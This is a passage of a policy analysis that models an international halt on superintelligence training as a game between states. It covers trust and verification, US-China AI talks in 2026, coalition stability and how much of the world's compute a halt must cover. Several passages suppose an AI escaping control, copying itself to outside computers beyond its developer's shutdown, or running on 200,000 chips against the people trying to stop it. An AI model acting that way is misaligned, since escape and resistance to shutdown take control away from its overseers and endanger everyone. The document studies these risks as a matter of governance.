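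A nuclear-armed rival could not ignore a project that was about to make its deterrent useless, so it might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the project survived, its builders would have to control a system stronger than any army. They would have had little time to learn how, because AI gives a decisive advantage only if it improves too quickly for others to keep up. If they kept control of it, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

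Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would race only if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the state it betrays gets 0. (Their printed table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than one-in-nine likely to cooperate.

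Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement, particularly because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that are hard to hide. They also conclude that the agreement would probably not need strong enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a shutdown, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman reply that once leaders understand the danger of an arms race, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough".

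Their argument holds in the illustrative model if p is above the threshold. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but write that both states would prefer restraint if racing had a "non-negligible" chance of ending in war, loss of control or political upheaval. Yet a 5% chance, which is not negligible, still produces a prisoner's dilemma in the model when catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good.

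They could answer that the dangers add up. If running carries a 5% risk of losing control and a separate 6% risk of an equally terrible war, the combined risk is just under 11%, and the state halts. In that case, however, the state complies because it fears attack, so the halt still depends on a threat of force even without a formal enforcement clause. The danger to democracy is a less reliable deterrent, because the leaders deciding whether to halt might be the ones who would gain power.

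The other condition is trust in the rival. In an assurance game where V equals D and q equals p, a state should halt only if it thinks its rival's chance of halting exceeds (1−p)V/(pL). With V at 1 and L at 9, a government that puts p at 30% needs to be only 26% confident that its rival will halt. At 20% it needs 44% confidence, at 15% it needs 63%, and at 11% it needs 90%. Weak verification is therefore enough when both governments are very frightened of superintelligence. When their estimates of p are near the threshold, they need to be almost sure of each other.

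Katzke and Futerman say that the confidence required falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens. That is true if nothing else changes, but a greater fear of losing widens the gap and raises the confidence required. With p again at 20%, raising D from 1 to 9 makes a rival's victory as bad as catastrophe. The payoff from mutual defection then falls from −1.8 to −5, yet the confidence required rises from 44% to 80%. This case best fits Katzke and Futerman's own assumptions, since they treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case outcome.

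One of their own examples leads to the same result. In it, America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If America considers a Chinese lead as bad as losing control, it builds, even though it is 80% confident that China would hold back. It would prefer to stop only if it were more than 90% confident.

Each government also has to be confident that the other fears superintelligence. Suppose both put p at 12%, so each would keep a halt it trusted, but each sees a 25% chance that the other puts p below 10% and will race. Each is then 75% confident that the other will comply but needs to be 81% confident, so both race even though neither wanted to. A government can't easily remove this suspicion by saying that it fears superintelligence, because one that was planning to cheat would say the same. Abraham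 and colleagues therefore treat verification and shared knowledge of the risks as necessary for cooperation, even where both countries would benefit from it. Cooperation is harder still when governments really do differ about p.

When p is below the threshold, trust isn't enough, and a halt needs a penalty that makes running alone worse than complying. The defector's loss from the penalty must exceed V − p(V+L). With V at 1, L at 9 and p at 5%, that is 0.5, or half the value of winning the race. If a defector has only an even chance of being caught, the penalty must be twice as large, which equals the full value of winning.

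## When governments disagree about the danger

Two governments can look at the same evidence and reach very different estimates of the risk. If one government's estimate is low enough, a halt can fail even though the other would have complied.

### One sceptic is enough

In the model from the previous section, victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and catastrophe −9. If the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one state races or both do, a state that trusts its rival to halt will also halt when it puts that risk above 10%. State A puts the risk at 20% and state B puts it at 2%. The table shows the payoff each state expects for itself.

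| Outcome | A's expected payoff (20% risk) | B's expected payoff (2% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| It runs alone | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| Only its rival runs | −2.60 | −1.16 |
| Both run | −1.80 | −0.18 |

B does better by running, whatever A does. If A knows B's estimate, it expects B to run. A would then get −2.60 by stopping and −1.80 by running, so it runs too. By A's estimate, both states now face −1.80 when both could have had 0. A still thinks the race has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe, but it joins because stopping alone would not lower that chance and would give any victory to B.

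B also expects to do slightly worse in a race than under a mutual halt, because when both run, the chances of winning and losing cancel out and only the 2% risk is left. B runs because it hopes to run alone. If A could see B's chips start up and could restart its own at once, B would gain nothing by starting. A halt can therefore include a sceptic if inspections are good enough, or if B's penalty for running exceeds 0.80.

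However, enforcement does not help in a deadlock. If defeat would reduce B's payoff by only 0.5, its 2% estimate is low enough for it to prefer a race to a mutual halt, so it would refuse even a halt that nobody could break.

### Why A cannot simply tell B

To pass the threshold, B has to raise its estimate from 2% to 10%. If it took a weighted average of the two estimates, it would have to give A's a weight of 44%, nearly as much as its own. That is a lot of weight to give a rival's estimate, and B has good reason to give it less, because A may be exaggerating the danger. If A privately put the risk at 2%, persuading B to stop and then racing alone would be worth 0.80 to A.

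A could offer evidence instead. But much of the best evidence comes from tests of unreleased models, and sharing it would reveal what those models can do. A may not even have it, because private companies carry out most technical evaluations, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. The companies have commercial reasons to hide what their systems can do and security reasons to hide their weaknesses. The paper also describes a wider loss of agreement about what counts as credible evidence and who has the authority to judge it. Two governments that each trust only their own experts might still disagree after seeing a complete set of test results.

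B could also be faking its doubt. Suppose B privately agrees that the risk is 20% but claims it is 2%. A state that really believed 2% would want at least 0.80 in compensation for halting. A values a mutual halt at 1.80 more than a race, so it should be willing to pay, and B would receive compensation it didn't need in order to halt. But if A suspects a bluff and refuses to pay, and B's doubt is real, both states race.

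Stopping first would be more convincing than a warning, because A has to give something up to do it. But if B genuinely doubts the danger, stopping first gives A its worst result, the −2.60 it expects from halting while B runs.

### Doubt, distrust and second place

A government can reject a halt without disputing the danger. It may expect the other side to cheat, or it may object to terms that would keep it permanently in second place. These refusals look alike from outside, and a government has little incentive to say which reason it has. In the model, either reason alone is enough to make B run.

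| B's objection | B's estimate of the risk | B's confidence that A will halt | Value of a mutual halt to B | B would halt if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is small | 2% | 100% | 0 | its estimate passed 10% |
| A will cheat | 20% | 30% | 0 | its confidence passed 44% |
| The halt keeps B behind | 12% | 100% | −0.3 | the halt cost it less than 0.2 |

Evidence of danger helps most with a government that doubts the danger. One that expects cheating needs inspections, and one that resents second place needs better terms. But these objections interact, because a government that sees more danger will accept worse terms. If B puts the danger at 12%, it refuses a halt that would leave it 0.3 worse off. At 20%, it would accept any loss below 1, which is as much as it would lose by being beaten in the race.

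### The pacing proposals of September 2026

In September 2026, American AI companies began to ask for a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), published on September 14, covers the commitments made by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), a series of executives had warned in the preceding weeks that the most advanced systems might escape human control.

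Amodei called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require cooperation with China. He also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and continued to support American export controls on advanced chips. These aims are consistent from an American point of view, because a bigger lead gives American companies more time to slow down before anyone catches them. To Beijing, the same proposal looks like a request to slow down while staying as far behind as possible. Some analysts already regard the chip controls as a form of pacing that the United States has imposed on China alone.

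China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. By "fearmongering," the ministry could mean that it doubts the danger or that it distrusts the people describing it. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk after spending years narrowing the gap. Su's explanation is mostly about China being behind in AI, but he is an outside analyst, and the ministry did not give that reason itself.

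There is better evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously. At about the same time, China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can upgrade itself. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei's position and the Chinese government's. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese regulators had shifted their focus this year from what AI says to what it does.

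A framework that lists a risk doesn't show how likely the government thinks it is, so two governments could both mention recursive self-improvement and still disagree about the danger. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main development strategy, and local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent. A ban on training wouldn't necessarily conflict with this programme, but a full shutdown would stop much of it.

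The plainest disbelief came from Trump, who in mid-September called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he had repeatedly dismissed such fears, while Xi was more measured and said that AI must develop under human control. The United States was ahead in AI at the time, and companies there were asking to slow down.

Neither president's statements reliably show what he believes. A country in the lead can express doubt about the danger to protect its industry from new rules. A country that is behind would gain if fear slowed the leader, so Xi's concern is also convenient for him. The model depends only on what each government would do, and by September neither had offered to slow its own companies. The pacing proposals also asked for less than a compute halt would, since companies would keep their chips running and develop new models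 more slowly. A government that rejects a slowdown is unlikely to accept a halt on similar terms.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments did agree on some smaller steps. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out chip export controls, which made it easier to accept but also set aside the American policy that most directly holds China back.

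Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24 and 25. The official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name misleadingly suggests that the talks are specifically about AI that is smarter than humans.

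The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This objection differs from calling the danger a hoax, because a president who came to believe in the danger might still refuse a halt that gave up the American lead.

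China's foreign ministry was cautious about the follow-up. On September 28 it said it was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). On October 8 a reporter asked when the first meeting of the dialogue would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

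In a November 10 speech on American aims, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and expected both sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue carried no commitment to slow development. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

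Shortly before the presidents met again, Washington gave Beijing new reasons for distrust. On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement that day, Mao objected to drawing ideological lines in AI or forming closed and exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

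Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control. Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". But the same day, he told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

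The main result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention such an agreement, so that report is best treated as unconfirmed. No separate session of the dialogue seems to have been reported by early December. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

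The military agreement restricts how the two countries use AI. Both can keep to it while training models as fast as they like, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. Bessent plainly thinks AI can be dangerous, but the danger he described comes from a rival's AI, and a government that fears that has a reason to develop its own faster. In the model, his argument raises D, the harm from losing the race, and leaves p, the risk of catastrophe, unchanged.

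### Countries that cannot win the race

A country with no prospect of building superintelligence should be easier to persuade, since it would lose only the AI services and investment that a halt would take away. If it values those at 0.2 and the harm from a catastrophe at 9 on the same scale, it should support a halt once it puts the risk from other countries' race above about 2%. It also has reason to fear being at the mercy of whoever wins.

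Yet Wilkinson and colleagues, writing in March 2026, found that most such countries were seeking growth and access to the technology. The European Union passed the most ambitious AI law, but its politicians have since moved from safety towards competitiveness, partly because of industry pressure and fear of an American backlash. The British government promised to regulate AI, then concentrated on attracting American investment. Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for technology, so they prioritise access to chips, data and computing power over making their own rules.

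These governments may think the danger is remote, but a worried government that depended on foreign AI would behave the same way. A country that gets its AI from an American company can't easily press Washington to switch off that company's chips, and it has little to offer Beijing in return for restraint. Wilkinson and colleagues add that governments disagree radically about how important AI will be, and that many of the diplomats who would negotiate an agreement know little about AI. Some countries therefore have no settled estimate of the danger.

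China would like the rules to be made at the United Nations, which gives these countries a voice. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN could impose a halt, because it generally can't override its members on technology and its search for consensus tends to produce the weakest text that everyone will accept. A text that a sceptical government would accept would be unlikely to halt anyone's AI compute.

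### Whether an accident would change minds

If both governments saw the same serious accident, neither would have to take the other's word for the danger. To raise B's estimate from 2% to 10%, the accident would have to be at least 5.4 times as likely in a world where building superintelligence ends in catastrophe as in a world where it doesn't. The same accident would raise A's estimate from 20% to about 58%. The two estimates would end up further apart, but both would have reached the threshold, which is what a halt requires.

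B would still have to trust A, and almost completely if B's estimate of the danger were only just above 10%. At an estimate of 15%, 63% confidence in A would be enough, but an accident would have to be about 8.6 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one to raise B's estimate that far. An alarming accident might therefore frighten both governments without stopping their race if they still had no means of inspection.

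Wilkinson and colleagues think that a crisis may be the only way past the present deadlock, and that governments should prepare for one. A crisis draws attention to a risk that experts already understood, changes how much leaders think inaction will hurt them, and weakens the people who normally block agreements. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tension had held up. The 2007–08 financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and stronger capital rules for banks. After the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities.

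These precedents support new safety rules more than they support a halt. None of them led to a worldwide shutdown of the technology that had failed. Countries went on running reactors after Chernobyl, and banks and computer networks kept operating. Wilkinson and colleagues chose crises that drew large responses, so their cases can't show how often a serious accident changes nothing. They acknowledge that crises have not reliably produced good governance and treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

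A crisis can fail to produce agreement because attention fades or another crisis replaces it. The response also stalls if governments dispute who has the authority to act. They can also disagree about what happened. When a model escapes its operators' control in one country, officials in another may blame careless engineers and conclude that their own laboratories are safe. They then see the rival's work as riskier but barely change their estimate of the risk from their own.

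The kind of accident matters as well. If criminals or a hostile state use AI in a devastating cyberattack, governments learn that the technology is powerful in the wrong hands, and many will want more of it for defence. Even a loss of control can show governments what the system could do for anyone who could control it. Suppose an accident raises B's estimate from 2% to 12% but also convinces B that winning is worth 2 instead of 1. The threshold then rises from 10% to about 18%, so B keeps running.

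Preparation could help with some of these problems. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, with agreed red lines and technical tools such as shutdown protocols that governments could use at short notice. They also want public AI safety institutes to have formal powers in a crisis, and expert contacts between countries to be working before one begins. Buterin's soft pause would need similar preparation, since nobody could install controls in the world's chips during an emergency.

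A conditional promise may also be easier to get from a sceptical government. One that thinks a loss of control is very unlikely can agree to halt if it occurs, because it expects never to have to keep the promise. The trigger has to be specific enough that the government can't later deny that it happened. For example, the trigger might be that a model has copied itself to outside computers and its developer can't shut it down. The other party also has to find out that this has happened.

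The incident channel agreed in September could carry that news, if both governments chose to use it. A government whose company had just lost control of a model would have to admit this to its main rival and reveal something about the model's abilities. It might prefer to keep quiet and hope to fix the problem. Kelly and colleagues argue for regular talks before the first crisis, so that officials don't have to start from nothing during one. Wang judged in September that neither government appeared ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

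## Why coalitions of many states leak or hold

A worldwide halt needs many governments to take part, and each can hope to benefit from the others' restraint without halting itself. Economists call this free-riding and have studied it most closely in environmental treaties, where a country that keeps polluting still benefits from its neighbours' cleaner air.

### Barrett's model of self-enforcing treaties

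No authority can force a country to join a treaty or stay in one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore asked which treaties would survive if every country did what was best for itself. In his model, the countries that sign jointly choose the policy best for their group, while each of the others chooses for itself. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

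Suppose ten identical countries share air. Each unit of pollution that one country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting x units costs a country x²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. If all ten act alone, each gains 9.5 after costs. Coalition members also count the benefit to each other, so each member cuts three units in a coalition of three and ten units in a coalition of ten.

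| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

With ten countries, the largest stable coalition has three members. None of the three would gain by leaving, and an outsider that joined them would see its payoff drop from 15.5 to 14. All ten countries would be far better off in the full coalition, but any one of them could then do even better, getting 81.5, by leaving while the other nine carried on. The coalition of three captures about 12% of the gain from full cooperation. With 100 countries, the largest stable coalition still has three members and captures about 0.1% of the gain.

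These numbers are invented, but the result is typical. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of such models and reports that the early ones usually produced coalitions of two or three countries. Barrett found that large coalitions can be stable, but mainly when cooperation would achieve little. He also modeled countries that meet repeatedly and can punish a cheat. Punishment hurts the countries that carry it out, so they are tempted to forgive, and he counted only threats they would carry out rather than renegotiate. Treaties among many countries still achieved little in this model.

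The result depends on what a departing country expects the others to do. In the example, the country that leaves the full coalition gets 81.5 only because the other nine keep cutting. If its departure made all of them give up, it would get 9.5, so it would stay. Grabisch and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between pessimistic and optimistic models to this assumption. In an AI halt, how the others respond probably depends on who leaves. The United States and China would each expect the halt to collapse if it left, but if a country with a few hundred chips withdrew, nobody would restart their data centres in response.

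Grabisch and colleagues show that a cost of leaving also makes larger coalitions stable. In the ten-country example, keeping every country in would take an exit cost of 31.5. The MIRI draft's withdrawal terms impose a very large exit cost, but they deter a state only if it expects the others to be able to enforce them.

### The sum of efforts and the weakest link

Preventing superintelligence resembles what economists call a weakest-link problem, like a dike that protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch. MIRI argues that a single careless AI project outside the agreement could nullify the restraint of every country inside it. Climate treaties are different because pollution adds up, so one that covers half the world's emissions does roughly half the job.

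Suppose ten states could each build superintelligence. Nine are careful and would each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the tenth is reckless and would have a 90% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is about 96% if all ten build it. If the nine careful states halt, the chance falls only to 90%. If the reckless state halts and the other nine build it, the chance falls to about 61%. Halting the reckless state therefore reduces the risk far more than halting the other nine, but the careful states are the most likely to join. MIRI warns that partial membership slows the most responsible developers and leaves AI development to the rest.

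A country that leaves a pollution treaty still free-rides on the cleaner air, but a state that leaves an AI halt to build superintelligence endangers itself along with everyone else. The more likely holdout is therefore a government that thinks its own project would be safe.

States can still free-ride on monitoring that other states pay for. MIRI expects this problem to be worst at the start, when few members share the work and many outsiders need watching. So it wants the large economies to join early and do most of the groundwork, which would let smaller countries join later at less expense.

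A state with no large stock of chips can't be the weakest link unless it rents computing power abroad or hosts somebody else's, so the number of members is a poor measure of success. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013), as described by Grabisch and colleagues, found that when countries differ, large coalitions can be stable if they include countries that contribute little. The extra members hardly reduce pollution. An AI halt could likewise collect 150 signatures from states with nothing to switch off. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly everyone else, and that the two leaders could suppress whatever remained if both were frightened enough.

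A halt with gaps can still delay superintelligence, even if it can't prevent it, so the weakest-link picture is too bleak in that respect. Most holdouts would need time to build it, and they would get less help if everyone else had stopped publishing research and selling chips.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Fear of a shared catastrophe can hold a coalition together without any penalties. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when countries know that crossing a certain line will ruin all of them and that staying on the safe side requires little sacrifice by comparison. Each country then has reason to do its part as long as the others do.

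Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 40 groups of ten students at the University of Magdeburg. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. In the basic version, every student lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Before choosing what to contribute, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding.

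Ten groups knew both the threshold and the loss. Another ten knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. A third ten knew the loss but not the threshold, which could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The last ten groups were uncertain about both.

| What the group knew | Average contribution (chips) | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
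| Threshold only | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups gave so little that catastrophe was guaranteed. The other four still had at least an 80% chance of catastrophe, and in all four cases the threshold, set by a spinning wheel, turned out to be higher than what the group had given.

The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold is known to be 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If a student expects the others to give their share, giving nothing saves €6 but loses €15 and a little of the group payment. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip, or €0.20 with the group payment. The chip costs the student €1 and is worth €2 to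 the whole group, so the students are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Uncertainty also changed how the students negotiated. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than groups that did, averaging about 166 chips compared with about 150, but gave half as much. When groups knew the threshold, 98% of students contributed at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged. Cooperation was fragile even in the successful conditions, where a single student's broken pledge caused each of the two failures.

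A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation succeeds when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fails when it is wide. With the stakes of the first experiment, the dividing line would be a range of about 16 chips, because a €1 chip then pays for itself. The range in that experiment was 100 chips. The review of later experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that an uncertain threshold is still better than none.

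The scale at which AI training becomes dangerous could lie anywhere in a very wide range. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale would produce dangerous capabilities, and better algorithms keep lowering it. A government can always argue that one more training run, slightly larger than the last, will probably be safe, and it may be right each time until a run produces those capabilities.

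A treaty can replace the unknown danger point with a number that inspectors can check, such as the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Everyone then knows what to do, as the students did with 15 chips. But a training run can exceed the limit without causing a catastrophe, as Grok 4's did by a wide margin. The draft's technical body would test models trained within the limit and could lower it if they were too capable, but those tests can't show how far above the limit the danger begins. Other governments therefore have to impose the penalty for a breach. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about the climate and recommend treaties with other incentives to join, such as the trade restrictions that helped protect the ozone layer.

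A full shutdown would avoid the problem of not knowing which training runs are dangerous, because there would be none. The students had an equivalent option of 200 chips, which guaranteed safety and would have been best for the group. Only about a third of those facing an uncertain threshold proposed it. Several told the experimenters that a lower target seemed more credible. Diplomats might likewise settle on a looser limit than they think safe.

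Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference in the experiment, which is more encouraging for governments that disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. But every student knew the loss would be at least €10, which was enough to make cooperation worthwhile, whereas a government may not be sure that AI would cause any catastrophe at all. Governments can also inspect each other and renegotiate, while the students made one choice without seeing anyone else's. The experiment is good evidence that an uncertain danger point weakens cooperation, but its failure rate is a poor guide to how often real treaties would fail.

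### Waiting until enough states have joined

A minimum-participation clause makes a treaty binding only after enough states, or certain required states, have joined. Until then, signatories don't have to halt anything, which spares those who join early the worst outcome of switching off their chips while their rivals keep theirs running.

The clause can also prevent free-riding. Suppose the ten-country treaty above takes effect only if all ten join. A country that stays out then gets 9.5 instead of 81.5, because the other nine don't act together, so it does better to join and get 50. If the treaty needs only eight members, a coalition of eight is stable, since any departure would end it. But its members get 34 each and the two outsiders get 65.5 each, so every country would rather be an outsider, and all ten may wait for others to sign first.

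For an AI halt, the entry-into-force clause could name the states that must join before the halt takes effect. Scher and colleagues consider the United States and China essential to any agreement, so the clause would probably name both. Either could then block the halt or demand concessions for joining. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes the same problem with ending an agreement. If an agreement can end only when a particular state joins a shared AI project, that state gains considerable influence over how long the agreement lasts.

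The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how long holdouts can delay an agreement. Governments adopted it in 1996, but it can take effect only after 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China signed but did not ratify, and 25 years after its adoption the treaty had still not taken effect.

A clause could instead require participating states to hold a minimum share of the world's compute before the halt takes effect. This avoids naming any state, but still gives a veto to any state with a large enough share. If the threshold is 90%, a state with more than a tenth of the world's compute can block the halt by itself, while a 75% threshold raises that to more than a quarter. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change similarly required ratifying countries to account for at least 55% of developed countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could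 not take effect without Russia, which delayed its start until 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

The Kyoto Protocol's threshold for entry into force used emissions shares from a fixed year. If a halt treaty used current shares of compute instead, its members could fall below the threshold before it took effect. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and states with 85% of the world's compute are ready to join and have stopped building. If the outsiders then double their chips, the members' share falls to 74% and the halt doesn't start. A fixed reference date would solve this, but it would ignore new chips that might make a holdout dangerous. Either way, governments would first have to agree on how many chips each of them has.

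Delay does more harm with AI than it did with emissions. At the recent rate of growth, the largest data centre would become about eleven times as big during a two-year delay. States might also build faster to strengthen their position before the limits took effect.

Some measures can begin without a clause that makes them wait for other states to join. Scher and colleagues outline a plan in which the United States and China first share information, then notify each other of major training runs and privately disclose their data centres, and only later accept limits. None of the early steps requires a state to stop while others continue, so states have less reason to wait for everyone to join.

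### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set a modest requirement for taking effect and gained very wide membership, with 191 parties today by Scher and colleagues' count. It took effect in 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. If the treaty had required all five nuclear powers from the start, it might not have taken effect for more than 20 years.

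Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in exchange they were to share in the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India has long objected to this division between states that may have the bomb and states that may not. China could object on similar grounds to a halt that preserves an American lead in AI.

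Four nuclear-armed states are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament were debating whether Iran should leave, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Scher and colleagues note that the treaty is nonetheless generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been.

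By that standard, a treaty can succeed despite a few dangerous holdouts. Each new nuclear power makes the world more dangerous, but the other members still benefit from every state that refrains from building nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure would be too many for a halt on superintelligence, and they compare the danger from a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. MIRI nevertheless says it would ideally like at least the Non-Proliferation Treaty's level of adherence. That level would be enough only if the few states outside the halt lacked the chips to build superintelligence, or if the members could stop them in time.

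## How much of the world's compute a halt must cover

A halt can tolerate a few holdouts only if they can't do much with the chips they have. A halt's coverage is the share of the world's AI compute that it stops, and the residual compute is whatever still runs outside it. Under a ban on training, chips that run old models under inspection count as covered, because inspectors would notice if the chips were used for a forbidden training run.

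Buterin and MIRI want a halt to do different things. Buterin sets a percentage of the world's compute that it must cover, while MIRI worries about the number of chips it leaves uncovered.

### Weakening an AI or preventing one

Buterin aims for a 90 to 99% cut in the world's compute. *d/acc* argues that if a near-superintelligent AI started to do dangerous things, having 10 to 100 times less compute could decide whether it won or lost a fast contest with the people trying to stop it. A trained AI needs chips to run copies of itself. If the world's chips could run a million copies, a 99% cut would leave enough for 10,000, while the number of people opposing the AI would stay the same.

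He doesn't ask for 100% because the last few percent include consumer devices and the chips of small countries. Covering those would mean putting kill switches in people's laptops and forcing harsh measures on countries, which he calls dystopian.

Scher and colleagues write that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion. They were responding to people who would monitor only new chips, not to Buterin. Those people reason that new chips will soon far outnumber old ones. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If monitoring had covered only later sales, the unmonitored share would have fallen to about 40% within a year, but the same 20 million chips would still be unmonitored.

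MIRI wants to stop anyone from training a superintelligence. To train one, a project needs enough chips to finish the training run in a reasonable time, however many chips stand idle in other countries.

Even for Buterin's purpose, the percentage of compute halted can be misleading. Suppose a runaway AI occupies 200,000 chips, all in a country that refused to join. Halting 99% of the compute everywhere else would limit where the AI can spread, but it would not take away any of the chips the AI is using. It would also deprive the people fighting the AI of most of their AI tools.

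### What the last one percent can train

If a halt covered 99% of the world's AI compute and one project held the rest, that project could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that AI companies first exceeded in early 2025, in about 15 days. At 99.9% coverage, the same run would take about 146 days. These estimates assume that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, each with a speed of 990 trillion operations per second, and that the project achieves a realistic 40% of that speed. At 99% coverage, the project would have 200,000 chips, which together would do about 7.9×10^19 FLOP per second. Dividing the run's total FLOP by this rate gives its length. At 99.9% coverage, the project would have 20,000 chips, so the run would take ten times as long.

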